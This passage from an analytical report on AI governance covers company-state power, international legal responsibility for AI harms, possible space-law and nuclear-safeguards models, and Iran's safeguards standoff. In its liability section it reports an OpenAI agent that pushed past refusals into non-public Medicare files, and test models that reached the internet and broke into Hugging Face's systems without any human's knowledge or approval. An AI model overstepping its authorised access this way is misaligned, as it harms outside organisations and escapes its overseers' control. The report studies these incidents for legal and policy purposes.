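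The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink services in Ukraine, so the service no longer depended only on Musk's goodwill. But Ukraine still depended on the US government and SpaceX for access. Reuters reported in February 2025 that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. A year later, Ukraine still needed SpaceX's cooperation to block terminals that Russian forces were using.

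### The Party and China's technology companies

Chinese companies have less protection from their government than Anthropic has from the US government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day. Ant restructured its business under the regulators' supervision, Alibaba paid an antitrust fine of about $2.8 billion in 2021, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

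It is hard to imagine Ma suing the government for retaliation and winning. The financial rules that the regulators cited may have been sensible, and the timing could have been a coincidence, but he had no independent court to decide either question. He reappeared in February 2025 at a meeting that Xi Jinping held with business leaders, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. By then the Communist Party wanted private companies to lead in AI, and the meeting signalled that they were back in favour.

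China's government has applied the same authority to AI. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. A 2017 law also requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. Companies have some influence, and the government softened the 2023 rules before finalising them, partly because industry and academics objected. But a company whose objections fail has to comply, and no Chinese developer has openly refused the military as Anthropic did.

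### How the rival theories fare

Starlink in Ukraine best supports Bremmer's 2021 idea that technology companies are a kind of sovereign, because Musk made a decision about a military operation that most people would expect a government to make. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon fits less well, because the company needed a court to protect it from the consequences, and the June order hardly fits at all. Bremmer's original essay allowed for such cases, since he also thought that states might reassert themselves.

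His 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Technopolar Paradox", is about his later worry, fusion. Musk is again the obvious example, since he was then leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort while his companies held large government contracts. China also fits, although the state dominates the companies there, while Americans often fear that companies will capture the state. The final stage of the June episode looks like fusion, since officials and Anthropic privately agreed on terms for a product used around the world. The Pentagon dispute counts against the idea, because the two sides spent most of a year in court.

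Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the main divide is between public governance and private control. In "Silicon Sovereigns" (2025), he argues that debates about AI neglect the growing imbalance between the two and dwell instead on the rivalry between the United States and China, or on the gap between rich and poor countries. He is right that most governments are on the weaker side, and Ukraine's experience supports him. But the division between public and private power does not explain who lost under the June order, which restricted access by nationality. The US government used a private company's control over its own servers to keep out both a British government agency and a German software company.

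Srivastava and Bullock's prediction of entanglement fits the Pentagon case closely. Just after blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon was pursuing a contract with it and wrote that the two sides were "very close". By August the government was discussing the use of Mythos in several sensitive areas. Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on AI four days after losing in Washington. However, the theory fits almost any outcome. If both cooperation and conflict confirm it, a government cannot use it to predict whether a company will obey.

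### Home states and other states

Which government was involved helps explain these disputes. A company's home state has jurisdiction over its headquarters, senior staff and main assets. The US government could cut off Anthropic's contracts, stop it from serving foreigners and threaten to compel it to supply Claude, and in theory it had further options, up to nationalising the company. Ukraine had none of these powers over SpaceX. A company that is weak against its home state can therefore still be strong against nearly every other state.

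A company's home state does not always win. American courts can overrule the government, as one did in August, and officials may hold back because they need the product or fear damaging an important industry. These limits come from the home state's own law and politics and do not give a company authority of its own. They protect companies much less in China than in the United States.

Some other states can also force a technology company to comply. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked Musk's social network X in August 2024, after it defied orders to remove accounts and had no legal representative in the country. The court also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of SpaceX's Starlink. X complied and paid its fines, and the court let it return in October. Brazil had this leverage because X wanted its millions of Brazilian users back and SpaceX had assets there.

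That kind of leverage may work less well on frontier AI. A government that bans a model also takes it away from its own companies and hospitals, and the better the model, the more they lose. A country with few paying customers cannot threaten much, and some developers may not care about a particular market. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data but could not recall the model weights the company had already published.

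A foreign government may also have to satisfy both the developer and the developer's home state, as the EU's cybersecurity agency apparently did over Mythos. If a model harms people in a country that has no power over the developer, that country has to turn to the developer's home state, which may not owe it anything.

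## Who is responsible when a company's AI harms another country?

Under current law, the company is usually responsible, and national courts handle most cases against it. Its home state is responsible only if the company acted on the state's behalf, or if the state failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. Governments disagree about whether that duty of care applies to computer networks. A 2026 breach in Australia is a good test of these rules because nobody disputes the basic facts.

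### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, and OpenAI had asked this one to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that it was an internal agent without the protections typical of public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

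OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email the next day and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and said he had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

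### When is a company's conduct the act of a state?

The rules on this come from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. A state is responsible if some conduct is attributable to it and that conduct breaches one of its international obligations. There are four main routes to attribution:

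- Article 4 covers the organs of the state, such as ministries, armies and courts. OpenAI is not one.
- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are exercising it. A private firm that guards prisoners is the usual example. No US law gave OpenAI any public function that involved looking up Australian health statistics.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The bar is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because Washington had not controlled the particular operations.
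- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran did this after students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going. The US government has not adopted the Medicare breach, and it is hard to think why it would.

The breach is therefore almost certainly not an act of the United States. OpenAI sells to the US government, but under article 8 a contract makes a company's conduct an act of the state only if that conduct was part of the contracted work. Regulatory power over a company, such as the US government's ability to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, also does not make everything the company does an act of the state.

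The answer would change if a US intelligence agency had been running the same agent. The agency is a state organ, and a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their instructions. Attribution does not generally require that anyone intended the result. Australia would still have to show a breach, but the United States could not easily avoid responsibility by blaming the software. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the lawyer Jaemin Lee thinks that increasingly autonomous systems may one day exceed human control so far that holding their creators or owners responsible would be problematic. The Verfassungsblog piece rejects this and argues that existing rules can attribute the conduct of AI systems to states directly or indirectly. That seems right for now, because a government chooses to deploy an agent, and accepting unpredictability as an excuse would give it a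 reason to use less reliable agents against other countries.

Article 8 may also apply when companies and governments work together. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* treats AI as a new area for public-private partnerships in cyber operations. If the Pentagon ordered an operation in which a developer's agent broke into a foreign ministry, the United States would probably be responsible for the break-in.

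### What must a state do to prevent harm?

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop someone else from causing harm. Under the duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to stop activity under its jurisdiction from harming other states. A state that takes those steps has met the duty even if the harm happens anyway.

The usual starting point is a dispute over a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia. From the 1920s, its fumes damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes fumes to injure another state's territory, when the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had to pay for the damage, and the tribunal set limits on how the smelter could operate.

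In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice made the principle more general. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court never established who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. It said that every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The state's knowledge is therefore important, but a court can infer it from the circumstances.

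States disagree about whether any of this binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts using information technology, but listed this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands have since said that due diligence is a legal obligation online. Britain, Israel and New Zealand doubt that enough states have behaved as if it were. Their doubt is reasonable, because customary law depends on what states do, and few governments have ever accused another of breaching this duty. Those who consider it binding can reply that the court in *Corfu Channel* stated a general principle and did not require proof of a separate custom for mines.

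Lawyers are now extending the argument to AI agents. An analysis in Just Security argues that states "arguably" have to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse, and would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as states. The word "arguably" is important here because many governments deny that even the narrower duty exists.

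Responsibility could also begin well before an agent does any damage. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* considers states that develop or acquire a military system without ensuring that it will comply with international law. For OpenAI's agent, the corresponding question is what the United States required of a company that was running agents without the usual protections.

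Australia would have trouble proving a failure of due diligence. There is no sign that US officials knew about the agent in June, and OpenAI itself says it did not learn of the breach until August. Australia would have to argue that the US government should have known that something like this could happen. It could point out that about a week before the breach, the government had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, so it evidently took the dangers of frontier AI seriously and had the means to act. Lawfare adds that OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request. But those measures mainly controlled who could use a model after its release, and such controls would not have stopped the Medicare agent, which was internal.

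Since the summer of 2026, several developers have admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems. If an American company's agent opens another government's files in 2027, US officials can hardly excuse themselves by saying they had no reason to expect it.

A further obstacle is that the UN norm concerns internationally wrongful acts, which strictly speaking only a state (or an international organisation) can commit. Australia's own published position uses the same phrase, so both could be read literally as excluding a private company's agent. Many scholars avoid this result by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a state had done it. Even under that test, reading some files may not be wrongful. States spy on one another constantly, and they disagree about whether entering a foreign network without damaging it violates sovereignty. The harm must also be serious,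 and Albanese himself described the direct implications as minor.

### Why the company has few duties of its own

OpenAI would be hard to hold responsible directly under international law, because treaties normally bind companies only through national law and customary law is mostly addressed to states. International law holds individuals responsible for a few crimes, such as genocide, but the International Criminal Court can try only human beings. A few international rules bind companies directly, but none would cover an AI agent that opened files on a foreign website.

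The closest thing to a general standard is the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They rest on a state's duty to protect people from abuses by companies, a company's responsibility to respect human rights, and access to a remedy for victims. Under the principles, a company should look for the harm its activities might do to people's rights, act on what it finds, track the results and report on them. This process, called human rights due diligence, is separate from the duty of states described above. The principles create no new legal obligations, and no court enforces them.

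The principles add a standard that investors, campaigners and legislators can apply to any company in any country. France has made a version of it compulsory for its largest companies. For an AI developer, the principles would support testing agents for harm to outsiders before letting them use the internet, and telling people quickly when something goes wrong. They are less help with the Medicare breach because the agent did not reach patient records. The injured party was a government, which has no human rights, so it is hard to name a person whose rights were violated.

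### What could Australia claim?

Australia's best claims against OpenAI are under national law, and even these are uncertain. The obvious criminal offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, which under Australia's Criminal Code requires that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. The agent did meet with refusals, and Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". But an agent is not a person in law, and no OpenAI employee seems to have known what it was doing. A prosecutor could instead try to show that the company tacitly permitted the offence, for example through a corporate culture that tolerated it, but this would be hard to prove when the access was an accident.

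Nobody has prosecuted OpenAI. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of press reports. It is unclear whether the access was illegal, according to Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which relies on the Associated Press, so HeadTopics goes too far in stating that the agent broke no current law. Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, and Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law.

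A civil claim would not need criminal intent. The Australian law firm Mallesons advises in *Agentic AI rogue agents real liability* that organisations will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do, including in negligence. Australia could argue that giving an agent access to the internet without the usual protections was careless. It could also sue in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Scarcella and Merken (2026) note in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that a California law, AB 316, prevents a developer from escaping liability merely by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

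The larger problem is that Australia has few losses to recover. It spent staff time investigating and is moving the data off an outdated system, but a court might not make OpenAI pay for work the system needed anyway. OpenAI's lawyers would also point out that the government failed to detect the breach itself and overlooked the email for a day and a half.

Australia could in principle ask the United States to end any continuing breach, give assurances that it will not happen again, and make reparation. For a minor injury without financial loss, reparation usually means an acknowledgement or an apology. But Australia would first have to prove a breach of due diligence, and it has no obvious court to go to, since the United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Suing a close ally over some statistics would also be a poor use of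 Australia's influence. Australia did get an apology from the company. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October.

Australia has responded mainly by writing new law. On 12 October the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies, but it has not published the full review.

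Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The offence would not require proof of intent. It closely resembles due diligence, except that the company would owe the duty directly and an Australian court could enforce it.

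Mandatory reporting should be easier to achieve than the new offence. Companies now decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The reach of the other rules is less clear. Arab48 describes them as applying to companies that want to operate advanced AI in Australia, but an agent on an American server may have no connection with Australia except the website it visits. Australia can make that a crime, but it will need cooperation from the company or from Washington to inspect the server.

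### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, two OpenAI models under test got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion was more serious than the one in Australia, but it raises fewer questions of international law. Both are private companies based in the United States, so no other state was the direct victim and the dispute belongs in American courts.

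Even there, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company would not take legal action for now and that US law needed amending to deal with such incursions, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. A private victim may have good commercial reasons not to sue a leading company in its own industry. But if it doesn't sue, no judge rules on what counts as reasonable care, and the next victim has no such ruling to rely on.

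If Hugging Face had been a French company, France could have taken up the company's claim against the United States through diplomatic protection. The company would normally have had to try the American courts first. France would also have needed to show that the United States itself had breached an obligation, which again depends on attribution and due diligence. France could also have chosen not to act, because a state has no general duty to pursue its companies' claims abroad. A private victim in another country is therefore arguably worse off than Australia was, because it cannot raise the matter state to state or pass its own laws.

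The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents in the Hugging Face case never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure, although no human had known of or approved what they did. The Medicare agent was also OpenAI's own. Because OpenAI was running its own agents on its own computers in both incidents, it is easy to say which company was in charge and which state had jurisdiction over it, but the law attaches few consequences to that.

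### Could AI copy space law?

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. They must also authorise private activities and continue to supervise them. A state therefore cannot disclaim responsibility for a private satellite, and no one has to show that it instructed or controlled the company. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies.

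The Liability Convention of 1972 adds rules on compensation. A "launching state" is one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If the object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state has to pay even if it took every precaution. For damage in space, the claimant has to prove fault. The injured state can claim directly from the launching state without going through the courts first. If the two states can't agree, either can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have consented to that.

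The one well-known claim arose in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and in 1981 accepted 3 million, without any Soviet admission of liability. That was a decent result against a superpower during the Cold War. But the satellite belonged to the Soviet government, so the case doesn't show how a state would respond if asked to pay for a private company's accident.

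Such a rule is attractive for AI because if Washington had to pay for damage by American AI agents abroad, it would have a financial reason to inspect the companies and make them carry insurance. It already does something similar with rockets. Companies need a federal licence to launch and must insure against harm to third parties up to a set amount, and the government may cover some of the excess. Under such a rule for AI, a victim abroad would not have to prove what American officials knew or find a way to sue an American company.

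Australia, however, would get no money under an exact copy of the Liability Convention, which defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property. The Medicare breach caused none of these. Hugging Face would get nothing either, because the convention excludes claims by the launching state's own nationals. An AI version would need a new definition of damage that included, for example, the cost of investigating and repairing a breached system, and probably a minimum amount to keep out trivial claims.

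Governments would also have to supervise AI differently from space launches. A government can examine each of the few hundred orbital launches a year in advance, but OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, too many for officials to authorise one by one. A government would instead have to license the developer and check its general precautions, much as it licenses an airline without approving every flight.

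The hardest problem is deciding which state is the equivalent of the launching state. Suppose an American company trains a model, a customer in Brazil builds an agent with it, and the agent runs in an Irish data centre and damages a hospital in Kenya. Under the space rules, several launching states can be liable for the same damage, and the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. That would help Kenya, but Ireland might reasonably object that it had only hosted the data centre. Open-weight models make the problem harder. A launching state keeps that status permanently, even if the satellite changes owner, so a country where a company once published a model might have to pay for strangers' misuse of it decades later. Few governments would agree to such a rule, and any that did would have a strong reason to forbid the publication of model weights.

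A narrower rule, which is much easier to defend, could make a developer's home state liable for harm abroad by agents that the developer itself runs during training, testing or research, on computers it controls. In principle, this would cover both of OpenAI's incidents, but not Hugging Face's claim, because Hugging Face is an American company. It would also exclude agents run by customers and open models run by others. The home state could recover what it paid from the developer. But it would first have to agree to the rule, and the United States has the least reason to agree because it would probably face more claims than any other country.

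## What did the nuclear regime control, and how?

The nuclear regime mainly controls two materials, plutonium and enriched uranium, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one of them. Governments first considered having an international body own the dangerous plants but could not agree on it, so countries and companies run the plants themselves while inspectors check that the material stays in civilian use. The regime has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low, but it depends on features of nuclear technology that AI only partly shares.

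Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are both hard to make. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to about 5 percent for most power reactors or about 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it out. The same plants can therefore supply a power station or a bomb, which makes it difficult to allow one and prevent the other.

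### Ownership or inspection?

In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they wanted international control of atomic energy, but they had not worked out how to achieve it. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee on the question, and a panel of five led by David Lilienthal did most of the work. One member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The State Department published their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in March 1946.

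Lilienthal's panel unanimously rejected any system that relied on inspection alone, including the simplest plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. A country could run its plants honestly for years and then use them to make weapons. Its rivals, fearing this, would have a reason to start secret programmes of their own.

The panel also doubted that inspectors could do the job. It cited an estimate that one large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and track where scientists worked, and they would see industrial secrets. Americans would probably resent this as much as anyone. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, so the inspectors would know less than the people they inspected and could miss unfamiliar methods.

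The panel proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and it alone would do research on nuclear explosives. Countries and companies could run safer facilities under licence. Because the authority would do research, it could attract good scientists and keep up with new methods.

Giving an international authority the sole right to mine uranium would have made cheating much easier to spot. When countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to work out what the uranium is for. Under the authority's monopoly, anyone else's mine would be a "red light" in itself, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it. But every country would have had to hand part of its industry to the authority.

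### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, and set up controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto because it expected to lose most votes in the UN at the time. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American approach and none against, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

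The original plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's additions, which are often blamed for the failure. It would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners and ended a bomb programme that Stalin had already made a priority. There was distrust in Washington too. According to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, did not trust the Soviet Union and thought it foolish to give up such a military advantage. The rule on vetoes may have mattered less than the argument over it suggests, because punishing the Soviet Union against its will could easily have meant war.

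### The bargain that governments accepted

By 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear weapons, so it was too late to prevent a nuclear-armed rival. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would receive fissile material (the plutonium and uranium that can fuel a chain reaction) from governments and put it to civilian use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its main jobs became promoting civilian nuclear technology and checking that countries did not divert it to weapons, and it never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described.

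Governments adopted something close to the system that Lilienthal's panel had rejected, in which inspectors checked plants that others owned. At first the inspectors usually covered only particular plants or shipments, while nuclear technology spread. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Sharing the benefits of a dual-use technology can win countries' cooperation but can also give them the means to break the rules.

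The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made the checks much broader. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country that joins promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA checks on all its nuclear material. In return, these countries keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A country can leave with three months' notice.

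The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. The treaty is openly unequal. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and only at selected civilian facilities. Other countries accepted this inequality partly because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb.

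After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. Each government applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences, so they apply to private manufacturers through national law. The guidelines did not stop the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan from trading centrifuge technology through private firms. His trade helped prompt Security Council Resolution 1540 in 2004.

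### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting and inspection measures. A country declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Facility operators keep accounts of the material, and the government sends reports based on them to the IAEA. Inspectors visit, compare the accounts with the material on site, and take measurements and samples. Between visits, cameras record activity, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

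Safeguards are meant to raise an alarm early enough for other governments to respond if a country takes nuclear material. They do not physically prevent the country from taking it. If the IAEA cannot verify that nothing is missing, its 35-country board of governors can report the case to the UN Security Council.

Two numbers define "early enough". The first is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The second is the time limit for detecting diversion, which is shorter for material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025 that its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

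The work is fairly easy at an ordinary power reactor, where the fuel comes in large assemblies that an inspector can count. It is much harder at a reprocessing or fuel plant, where the material is a liquid or powder that flows through pipes and sticks to equipment. There the inspectors compare what should be in the plant with what they can measure:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + material received) − (material shipped out + closing stock)

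Ideally the result would be zero, but in practice every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate, and the overall measurement error is 1 percent. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so someone could take enough plutonium for a bomb and the loss would be well within the normal error.

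The problem is worse if inspectors want to be confident. Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, the IAEA would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. A theft would have to be about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the IAEA to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. Checking the books every month shrinks the error in each period, but a patient thief could then take a little each month.

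This uncertainty has caused trouble in practice. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as residue inside a Japanese fuel plant. Nobody had stolen it, but accounts alone could not prove that. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* discusses a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew attention to the technical and political obstacles at such plants. The usual reply is that the IAEA also uses cameras, seals and radiation detectors, which a thief would have to get the plutonium past.

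Some critics think the significant quantities are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb needs 3 to 6 kg of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill. If so, a skilled builder could make two bombs from 8 kg, and more than 20 from the 80 kg in the example.

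### What Iraq changed

Accounting also cannot detect an undeclared plant. Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the research centre that the earlier inspectors had visited. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient.

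The IAEA had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol to address this. A country that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a wall, because tiny particles of uranium can reveal work that a country has tried to hide.

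The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and countries with something to hide have a reason to stay out. Iran applied it for some years without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021. But most countries with nuclear material now have one in force, so a refusal at least attracts attention.

For AI, this suggests that inspecting a company's declared data centres would not be enough. Inspectors would also need a way to find undeclared ones, for example through records of chip sales and electricity use. A copied model leaves much less evidence than a uranium plant does, and there is no obvious equivalent of a dust sample.

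### Where private companies stood

In the United States, the government at first controlled nuclear materials and production, then gradually allowed private ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal commission ownership of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that could make it. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran some of the plants as government contractors. From 1954 a private company could own a reactor if it had a licence, although the government still owned the fuel. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964.

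The NPT binds companies only through their governments. A country makes an agreement with the IAEA and passes laws that require its companies to keep accounts of their nuclear material and let inspectors in. If a company turns an inspector away, the IAEA takes it up with the government. Treaties usually reach companies this way, and the arrangement has worked at private facilities for decades in countries such as Japan and Germany. Even in the United States, the IAEA can select privately owned plants for inspection from a list the government provides.

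Companies worried about industrial espionage. West Germany and Japan raised this during negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since their firms would be open to inspectors while Soviet ones would not. The standard safeguards agreement therefore requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and to concentrate on certain points in a plant. At centrifuge plants, whose owners guard their designs closely, inspectors make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls.

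These compromises are good evidence against the claim that AI companies cannot accept inspectors because their secrets are too valuable. The comparison isn't exact, because a centrifuge hall is hard to steal, while a model's weights are a file that an inspector with too much access might be able to copy.

### The record

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because many countries did not want the bomb, could not afford it or relied on American protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes.

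Some individual cases are easier to judge. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991, and the IAEA later checked that they were gone. In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The inspectors did their job, but other governments could not agree on an effective response. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

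The IAEA still carries out inspections on a large scale. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and conducted more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

Iran is the regime's hardest current case. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations, after it had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. If all of it was enriched to 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but nobody outside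 Iran can confirm how much survived.

Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Inspectors aim to detect any diversion of nuclear material within a month, but by November 2026 they had not seen the material for about 17 months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that on 13 November the IAEA said it could not rule out a diversion, which is different from finding that one had occurred.

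Iran told the IAEA (2026) that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. It has a point about incentives, since a country that expects to be bombed may be less willing to show inspectors where its material is. But the treaty does not excuse a country from accounting for its uranium, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany say there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

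In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The council is unlikely to do much, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action. Baruch's problem is therefore still unsolved. Iran says it has not decided to leave the treaty, although on 12 November a powerful clerical body called for a discussion of withdrawal (Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

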